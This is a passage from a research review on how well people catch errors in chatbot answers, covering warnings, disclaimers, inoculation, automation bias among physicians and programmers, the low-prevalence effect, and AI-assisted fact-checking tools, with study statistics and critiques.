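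No published trial seems to have tested either lesson. Trials of lateral reading on websites give some reason for optimism, because they show that students can learn to leave a page and search. But finding out who runs a website helps a student judge everything on it, whereas a chatbot answer may contain a dozen unrelated claims, and a student who checks one learns little about the others. A lesson would therefore have to teach students which claims to check, perhaps those that matter most to their decision.

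Searching has also changed since researchers tested those lessons. Ayre and colleagues point out that Google now shows AI-written overviews in search results in more than 100 countries. A student who leaves a chatbot to check its claim may find another model's answer at the top of the page and have to scroll past it to reach an independent source.

Students would also need to learn what it means when a search finds nothing. Someone who searched for the match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv would have found no report of it, which is strong evidence against the chatbot's claim because the results of European football matches are always published. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence if the chatbot had described a village meeting or an unpublished letter, since a real one might not be mentioned online either.

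## Warnings and prebunking aimed at AI output

Most chatbot users will never take a lesson on how language models fail, but many have seen a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A warning takes almost no effort to add and appears just as people read an answer.

But a warning, like the general lessons on how models work, gives people a reason to doubt every answer without teaching them how to tell which ones are wrong.

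### What a constant warning can do

A warning is evidence against an answer only if it appears under a larger share of false answers than of true ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are false and all 1,000 carry the same warning, an answer with the warning still has a 10% chance of being false, so the warning doesn't help readers identify the false ones. If the warning instead appeared under 50 of the 100 false answers and 45 of the 900 true ones, 53% of the answers with it would be false, compared with 5.5% of those without it.

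A warning that appears only sometimes can be just as uninformative. For *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) asked two models about ten eye problems, five times each. A disclaimer that the model could not give a medical diagnosis appeared significantly more often in DeepSeek R1's answers than in ChatGPT-4o's. But the researchers judged 38% of DeepSeek's answers potentially harmful, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's, a difference that may be due to chance. A patient who took the disclaimer as a sign of danger would have been warier of DeepSeek, even though its answers were, if anything, safer.

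A constant warning may still affect how people judge answers. Someone who thought chatbots never erred may become more willing to flag any answer, as after course B in the worked example. Or the warning may make people think harder and use what they already know, which could raise d' even though the warning doesn't identify the error.

### A warning beside invented answers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment that included true answers as well as false ones, had an encouraging result. The researchers showed 419 Americans 18 answers to general questions, all written by GPT-3.5: six true, six with a minor error and six with a major one. They got the model to invent the errors by presenting the task as a game. One question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The true answer was white, the minor error was "pale violet", and the major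 error was neon green, supposedly a secret that space agencies had guarded.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw each answer with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy on a five-point scale. In the table, a rating of "inaccurate" counts as a flag, and the values of d' and c come from group averages.

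| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers flagged | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors flagged | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major errors flagged | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| d' for minor errors | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| d' for major errors | 1.32 | 1.59 |
| c for minor errors | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| c for major errors | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The warning lowered belief only in false answers. Average accuracy ratings fell from 3.29 to 3.13 for minor errors and from 2.56 to 2.30 for major ones, but stayed at about 4 for true answers. People flagged more errors without flagging more true answers, so the warning improved sensitivity, as with course A. The gain was modest, and its size depends on how "unsure" responses are counted. If they also count as flags, d' rises by only about 0.1 for both minor and major errors.

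The size of the error mattered much more than the warning. People without the warning caught 48% of major errors, while people with it caught only 32% of minor errors and rated 46% of them accurate. Even without the warning, people flagged 25% of minor errors but less than 9% of true answers, which is clearly better than guessing, although Nahar and colleagues describe detection of minor errors as at or below chance.

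Several features of the experiment probably helped the warning work. Some of the false answers contained clues that they were false, such as mentions of secrets and revelations. Two thirds of the answers were false, so a closer look was usually worthwhile. The researchers also asked about accuracy after every answer. Even under these conditions, the warning didn't significantly reduce how often people liked or shared false answers.

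### One disclaimer, two tasks

If warnings work by making people look again, they should help most when a second look can reveal a mistake. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a disclaimer on two different kinds of task. 400 Americans answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again.

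The researchers randomly assigned people to see the advice in one of four forms. One group saw it alone, and another saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third group saw it with coloured highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer.

The table includes only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Rejecting bad advice counts as a hit, and rejecting good advice counts as a false alarm. In the jar task, a person counts as following the advice if their answer moved more than halfway towards it.

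| Task and form of advice | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, advice alone | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Logic, disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Logic, highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Logic, answer left out | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| Jars, advice alone | 39% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 47% | 26% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Jars, highlighting | 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
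| Jars, answer left out | 55% | 55% | 0.00 | −0.13 |

The disclaimer made people better at telling good advice from bad on the logic questions. On the jars, people rejected more advice of both kinds, and d', which measures how well they told the two apart, barely changed. With stricter or looser definitions of following the advice, d' rises slightly for the jars too, but Bo and colleagues found no significant improvement there under any definition.

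The disclaimer may have produced this pattern by prompting people to take a second look, since careful rereading can reveal a flaw in a written argument but not the number of beans hidden behind other beans. However, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't, which counts against this explanation.

The logic result is also fragile. It rests on two questions, and the improvement in how well people used the advice was barely significant (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues tested three changes to the advice on two tasks, and even if none of the changes worked, at least one of six such tests would look significant by chance about a quarter of the time.

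Unlike a disclaimer, highlighting marks particular words, so it could in principle point to an error. But on the logic questions, it mostly made people more suspicious. One likely reason is that a word can have a low probability just because the model might have chosen a different one, even if the statement is true.

### Medical students and the standard warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's standard warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. The researchers randomly assigned students to see this feedback with a prominent copy of the warning or with no warning.

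Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The trial therefore found no sign that the warning made them more suspicious. Each case included signs of both diagnoses to make it ambiguous, so the trial measured how readily students took advice and provides no estimate of d', their ability to tell good advice from bad.

But the title is too firm. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis runs from less than half to about 2.6 times the odds without a warning, so a useful effect remains possible. The students also had little room to become more cautious, because they already ignored most of the advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that further warnings would make little difference. A warning might do more in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where participants accepted most of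 Theta's false answers.

There was one hint that the warning made students think. Of the students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those warned explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those not warned, though this gap could be due to chance. The trial didn't test a more strongly worded warning, so it can't show whether one would work better.

### Inoculation against an AI-written article

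A longer warning can explain why AI output is sometimes wrong. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested this form of inoculation in two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans. The warning aimed to discredit the source, whereas most prebunks teach people about misleading techniques.

Participants read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. To produce it, the researchers asked ChatGPT for one-sided or false arguments and edited the results, as a propagandist might. A control group read a harmless article instead. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

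In the first experiment, the inoculation was a 174-word passage about biased training data and invented claims. The second used a 301-word version, which added that AI tools can invent statistics, quotes and studies and attach them to real or fake experts. The article in that experiment included a fabricated expert, conference and statistic. It cited a Professor Michael Roberts as having shown at a conference that tax incentives raised innovation and patent filings by 30%.

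Some people in the second experiment read a 77-word debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised criticisms of the theory. The table shows effects in Cohen's d, compared with people who read only the AI-labelled article. Most values are estimates from the published test statistics.

| Treatment | Trust in AI information | Agreement with the article's position |
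|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, inoculation | −0.43 | −0.07 (may be chance) |
| Experiment 1, ChatGPT's standard disclaimer | no clear effect | −0.07 (may be chance) |
| Experiment 2, inoculation | −0.38 | −0.25 (may be chance) |
| Experiment 2, debunking | no clear effect | −0.36 |
| Experiment 2, inoculation and debunking | −0.72 | −0.65 |

The inoculation lowered trust in AI both times but did not significantly weaken the article's influence. People can distrust AI in general and still find a particular argument convincing. The inoculation taught participants that AI can invent experts, but it didn't tell them whether Professor Roberts was real. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants knew too little about economics to see what was wrong with the arguments.

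The inoculation may still have a small benefit. Each group had about 100 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. Across the two experiments, the inoculation reduced agreement by about 0.16 on average, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.35.

For the same reason, the experiments don't show that debunking works better than inoculation. Debunking had a significant effect and inoculation did not, but the difference between them could easily be chance. The combination did better than either alone, but the results don't show that it eliminated the article's influence, as Spearing and colleagues say it did. The article had raised agreement by about 0.85 standard deviations, and roughly 0.2 remained after both treatments, which could be chance or a real effect.

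These results don't show whether people became better at telling true from false, because nobody read an accurate AI-written article on the subject. The fall in general trust shows that people became more suspicious, which might have led them to reject good information as well. Debunking a fluent model error also requires someone to find it first. A newspaper or fact-checker can do that for an article that thousands of people read, but not for an answer that a chatbot wrote for one person.

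### Warnings that say where to look

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. Information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising. They cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which such information helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. This fits the results of the lessons that named risky topics.

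Even a general warning that works at first may stop working. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are false, 19 out of 20 warnings accompany a correct answer, and users may learn to ignore the warnings, which engineers call alarm fatigue. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new users or for tools that people use only occasionally, and mention showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely. That would make them informative, but developers would have to know when errors are likely. None of the experiments with disclaimers lasted long enough to test whether the effect fades.

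Companies may also undermine their own warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer usually advertises the same tool as reliable. Companies are also dropping some disclaimers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) tracks statements that a model is not a licensed medical professional and cannot replace one. The MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn told O'Donnell for *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that dropping these statements makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the tools more.

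How much protection people lose without a warning is unclear. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, conditions favoured the warning, and people who didn't get one missed six to nine more of every 100 false answers than people who did.

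## Where trained people still miss errors

Even after lessons and warnings, people in the trials accepted many false answers. Most of the lessons were short, but doctors with 20 hours of AI training, radiologists with years of practice and programmers who could read the code in front of them also missed errors. They did so for several reasons, and a longer course of the same kind would address only some of them.

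### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. The most direct test on people with AI training is a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. The course lasted 20 hours, ten times as long as the French school workshop.

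Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician. Three other physicians then graded the participants' reasoning without knowing who had received which advice.

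Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the first group. These figures include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

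The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable but not whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also had no group without access to ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect good advice that only the control group received. Even a doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would have had less help than the control group.

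*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people who saw a model's output with people who worked alone, though it did not test people trained to use AI. It covers 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing the output raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the model got right. There was no clear gain on questions it got wrong, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

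### Not knowing which part is wrong

General lessons and warnings give a reader the same reason to doubt every claim in an answer. If one of 12 claims is false, a reader who flags three at random has a one in four chance of catching it, but each true claim is just as likely to be flagged, so the reader's ability to tell true from false (d') is 0. To do better, the reader needs a reason to doubt the false claim more than the others. When a model states the error fluently, that reason usually has to come from knowledge of the subject.

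The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much such knowledge helps. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
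|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got most of the mammograms wrong. The suggestions were short category ratings, not fluent prose. According to the review, a language model's confident wording could plausibly make automation bias worse, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

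Programmers have a similar problem with code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by language models, half of which were wrong. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. That is a hit rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%, which gives a d' of about 0.6.

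One assertion was about a function that finds the numbers two lists have in common and returns each of them once. The assertion looked reasonable but was wrong when the first list repeated a number. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the assertion required two. A programmer who suspected a mistake would still have had to think of trying a list with a repeated number.

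Written explanations of the assertions did not help programmers overall. Programmers made worse judgements when the explanations were inaccurate or incomplete than when they were accurate, yet these flawed explanations made them more confident than having no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

If trained people miss errors partly because they don't know where to look, telling them should help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases, again with planted errors in three. Some saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how far to trust each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show how much each cue helped, but only the traffic light gave information about individual cases.

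### Feeling sure

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they needed to recheck their answers in two experiments led by Aalto University in Finland. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which 246 people in the United States solved 20 logic problems with ChatGPT-4o. They got 13.0 right on average but believed they had got 16.5 right. ChatGPT alone did slightly better, averaging 13.65. When describing how they had worked, 59% said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, copying in questions and not assessing its answers critically.

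Participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI higher solved no more problems than the others, but overestimated their scores more (a correlation of 0.21). The correlation was almost the same (0.20) among the 245 AI users in the second experiment, where participants could earn a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Helsinki research institute HIIT, Aalto professor Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". That claim goes further than the data. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences in overconfidence between people. Judging by the published statistics, a person one standard deviation above average in technical understanding overestimated their score by less than one question more than an average person did. Participants also rated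 their own AI literacy, and people who overestimate their test results may also overestimate their knowledge of AI. Nobody in the experiments took a course, so the results can't show that AI literacy training causes overconfidence. But they are a reason not to assume that people who know more about AI are better at judging their own work with it.

AI may not have caused the overconfidence. In the second experiment, people overestimated their scores by about 3.8 questions with ChatGPT and 3.9 without it.

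Confidence in each answer matters more for catching errors than the estimate of the total. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.62 (0.5 is guessing). The programmers who judged assertions rated their confidence at roughly 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or not. A person who rechecks only the answers that feel uncertain will therefore leave most errors unchecked.

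### Checks that could not have found the fault

People may check an answer and still miss an error because the check would give the same result whether or not the error was there. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 people using a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself. Each person had six Python tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct; in two, it visibly failed a compulsory test; and in two, it passed the test but contained a hidden fault, which the researchers call a silent defect. According to the instructions, the test covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

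Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Number of the 71 silent defects |
|---|---|
| Participant checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
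| Participant fixed the defect | 26, plus 2 without a targeted check |

In all but six of the failures, people did more than the study required, so laziness explains few of them. But in 23 cases they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five others they tested for a sensible risk but not the actual defect, and in another five they produced evidence of the defect without realising what it meant.

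One task was to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the fault. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and the faulty code would show the full charge. To think of that test, a person has to consider what could be wrong and how it would affect the result.

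Participants rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Programming knowledge was a better predictor of success. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not measurably related to success. Knowing the subject also helped the radiologists and the people solving logic problems, but claiming to know about AI did not.

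After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks no more often than before, but they recognised more of the defects. They may have learned what to look for from their own misses, or simply learned that the tasks contained traps. Every participant saw the results, so practice alone could also explain the improvement.

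Readers can also apply generic checks to a chatbot's answer, such as asking the chatbot whether it is sure, rereading the answer, or seeing that a link leads to a respectable site. A false claim can pass all of these checks.

### When errors are rare

A reader's flags become less reliable as errors become rarer, even if the reader's skill stays the same. In the worked example, the reader flagged 60% of false statements and 10% of true ones after course A. The next table applies those rates to 1,000 statements.

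| Share of statements that are false | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 80 |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 40% | 40 |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% | 20 |
| 2% | 12 | 98 | 11% | 8 |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 6% | 4 |

If a reader flags 60% of false statements and 10% of true ones, three in five flags are right when a fifth of the statements are false. When only 2% are false, about one flag in nine is right, and the reader investigates 110 of every 1,000 statements to find 12 errors. To make 60% of flags right again without catching fewer errors, the reader would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.8%. That would raise d', a measure of how well the reader distinguishes true statements from false ones, from 1.53 to about 2.65. Facebook's tips raised d' by only 0.19.

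It can therefore be sensible to flag fewer statements when errors are rare. Suppose this reader, with a d' of 1.53, wants only to make as many correct judgements as possible. With the best threshold, the reader would catch about 45% of the errors when a fifth of statements are false, but only about 4% when 2% are. Raising the threshold is a mistake only if missing an error does much more harm than a needless check, as it would with a drug dose.

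Research on visual search shows that people do adjust in this way. In one experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes it mainly to a change in response bias, not in sensitivity. People demand more evidence before they report a target, and they may give up sooner.

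Professional training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also occurs among trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback helped. This also produced more false alarms, so it worked at least partly by making people more willing to report a target.

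Feedback on every decision can make people miss more errors. When errors are rare, the feedback mostly confirms that nothing was wrong, so people learn not to expect errors. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how people detect fake identity documents, found no support for feedback as a remedy. It adds that nobody could give such feedback at a real checkpoint, where screeners are needed because the right answer isn't known. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments without feedback in which the tendency to miss rare items was weaker or absent. When people sorted ambiguous items, the tendency sometimes reversed, and they began to count more borderline cases as examples of the rare category.

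These experiments used images, not prose, and chatbot users rarely find out whether an answer they accepted was false. The low-prevalence effect might therefore be weaker for them. Still, the coding study provides weak evidence that correct work from an AI makes people less vigilant. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people.

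Trials probably overstate how often people catch errors in everyday use. Both physician trials planted errors in half of the cases, and the radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the later mammograms. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* acknowledges the same problem in its test, where half of the emails were fraudulent. Participants also knew what the study was about and had unlimited time, which would have made them more careful.

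Outside a study, people often don't stop to judge what they read. *Many phish in the 𝒞* models how people deal with fraudulent emails. In the model, people are very likely to catch one when they deliberate, but never do when they act on routine or impulse, so training should make them deliberate more often rather than better. The same may be true of chatbot answers.

### Better models and the choice of what to check

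As models make fewer errors, people will probably catch a smaller share of them. That need not leave people worse off. If the share of false statements fell from 20% to 2%, and the share of those a reader caught halved from 60% to 30%, the errors the reader missed would fall from 80 to 14 in every 1,000 statements. But the reader would catch only 6 errors instead of 120, so their checking would provide much less protection. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. GPT-4o's errors fitted fewer teachable patterns than GPT-3.5-turbo's. People may also trust a more reliable model with more important decisions.

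Errors are not yet rare on every subject, as the tests of election answers showed. Where they are rare, a reader can do better by choosing claims for what depends on them than by waiting for one to look suspicious. A check is worth making if

p × h × L > k

where p is the chance that the claim is false, h is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the loss from acting on a false claim, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose 2% of claims are false, and a two-minute search would expose 90% of the false ones. The search is then worthwhile if acting on the error would cost more than about 111 minutes of the reader's time, or something of equal value. Few of the claims in a typical answer matter that much.

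Readers can follow this rule without sensing which claim is false, so it avoids making them doubt everything equally. It also excludes checks that could not reveal the error, because h is close to zero for them. For a patient who asks a chatbot about a medicine, the dose is worth looking up in the leaflet even if it looks right, while an odd-looking discovery date can be ignored.

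## Checking with the help of tools and other models

It is worth checking more claims when each check takes less time or is more likely to reveal an error. Software can help with both by finding sources or offering a second opinion when someone has to judge an answer, and the user does not need to learn anything first. But many of these tools are themselves language models, which also make errors, and people may accept a tool's result as readily as the answer they meant to check.

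### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested what an AI assistant should show people who check facts. Raters recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

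Working alone, the assistant judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while an unaided rater averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters. The main experiment used these hard sentences and had ten groups of about 72 raters, nine of which saw some version of the assistant's output.

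| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the assistant's verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | no clear gain | 86% | clearly worse than unaided |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear gain | 84% | clearly worse than unaided |

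Raters who saw the verdict and reasoning followed the assistant whether it was right or wrong, so they gained little overall. Search results with quotations were the only display that clearly raised accuracy, and they did not make raters less accurate when the assistant was wrong. A quotation gives a rater evidence to weigh against the particular claim, which a general warning cannot do.

The gain may be smaller than the table suggests, because the unaided figures are slightly inconsistent. If the assistant was right on 60.5% of the sentences, scores of 71.3% and 61.5% should average about 67%, not 69.3%. At least one of those two scores is probably too low.

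The benefit also disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were without help.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found similar results when people checked answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% were false. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a model. The passages were faster to use than the full article and led to about the same accuracy. The explanations were also fast, but people who read them missed more errors. The researchers had asked the model to justify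 every answer, including the false ones, though some of its explanations indicated that the answer was wrong.

Explanations can sometimes help. On law school logic questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who read a model's explanations recovered from its errors most often. On a second task they recovered least often, though that difference may be due to chance. Explanations are probably most useful when readers can test each step.

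### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

A much larger study suggests that help can make raters repeat a model's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. Some questions were about facts or reasoning, and others asked whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe.

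Some raters worked alone and others had one of two assistants. The first, based on Claude Sonnet, offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. The second, based on Gemini, divided the question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The most common answer among three raters counted as the group's answer.

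The researchers then sorted the questions by whether the same model had answered correctly on its own. The last column of the table is calculated from their other published figures.

| Raters | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | about 76% |
| With candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 84% |
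| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | about 78% |
| With subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 89% |

Raters corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors, but their overall accuracy barely changed because they did better on the questions Sonnet got right. Sonnet got 34.7% of the questions wrong. Raters' accuracy on those questions fell by 16.1 points, which lowered their overall accuracy by 5.6 points. Their accuracy on the other 65.3% rose by 7.3 points, which raised it by 4.8. The net drop was less than a point.

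Raters seem to have found the wrong answers persuasive. When the first assistant's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, raters who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of detecting lies and 16% on a test of emotional intelligence. A random pick would have been right at least a third of the time, and the screen didn't show which answer the assistant preferred. The second assistant often left raters little to do. On questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

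Shi and colleagues warn that these are "observational condition comparisons, not identified causal effects". They ran each condition as a separate online study and have no record of randomly assigning participants to conditions, so the assisted raters may have differed from the others. The assistants also lacked web search on two sets of questions for which the comparison models had it, so an assistant may have given raters a different answer there from the one the researchers used to sort the questions.

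The results also varied greatly between tasks. Both assistants raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about fairness, but the first lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions. In the earlier study *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who saw a model's output did not become less accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Help from a model therefore does not always lead people to correct fewer of its errors, but overall accuracy alone cannot show whether it did.

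### Arguments, research and second opinions

A tool could also make people consider that the model might be wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this with people who knew that the model was usually but not always right. The questions were about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so most participants had little relevant knowledge.

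In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with a version of GPT-3.5 that had got three of the four right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These people moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. The two groups' overall accuracy did not clearly differ (73% and 69%), and neither group did better than the 75% that the model scored alone. The advantage on questions the model had got wrong comes from an unplanned analysis, so that result needs to be replicated.

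In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model. Freelancers with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, both below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

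The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People who found support for one claim in an answer may have felt reassured about its conclusion. The list may have failed simply because most of its suggestions were unhelpful. Experts thought that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

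Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but two scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored lower than almost all of the 106. With only ten people this proves little, but seeing AI answers may lower the best researchers' scores while raising the weakest researchers' scores.

Asking another chatbot is an easier way to get a second opinion. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could use a web search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Those who consulted more AI sources were more accurate overall, but the link was clear only on questions the first chatbot had answered correctly. Consulting a second AI seems to have helped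 people confirm true answers, but it did not clearly help them catch false ones.

That would make sense if the second AI often made the same mistake. Shi and colleagues found that errors by Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions. The correlation between raters' errors and models' errors was 0.41. A person is therefore a more independent check on a model than another model is, even if the person makes more mistakes.

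Visits to ordinary websites did not predict accuracy in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. However, the researchers had taken the chatbot's false answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm them.

### Who uses the tools

A checking tool helps only if people use it. Liao and Sundar randomly assigned the users of their false health assistant to one of four versions. One had a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. In another, users could not continue until they clicked a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. The third made this check optional, and the fourth had no check.

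According to McVerry, the icon alone did not reduce trust, much as disclaimers had weak effects in other experiments. Trust was lower only among people who clicked a button, and those who clicked the optional button may have been more doubtful to begin with. The assistant was always wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether checking also makes people doubt true answers.

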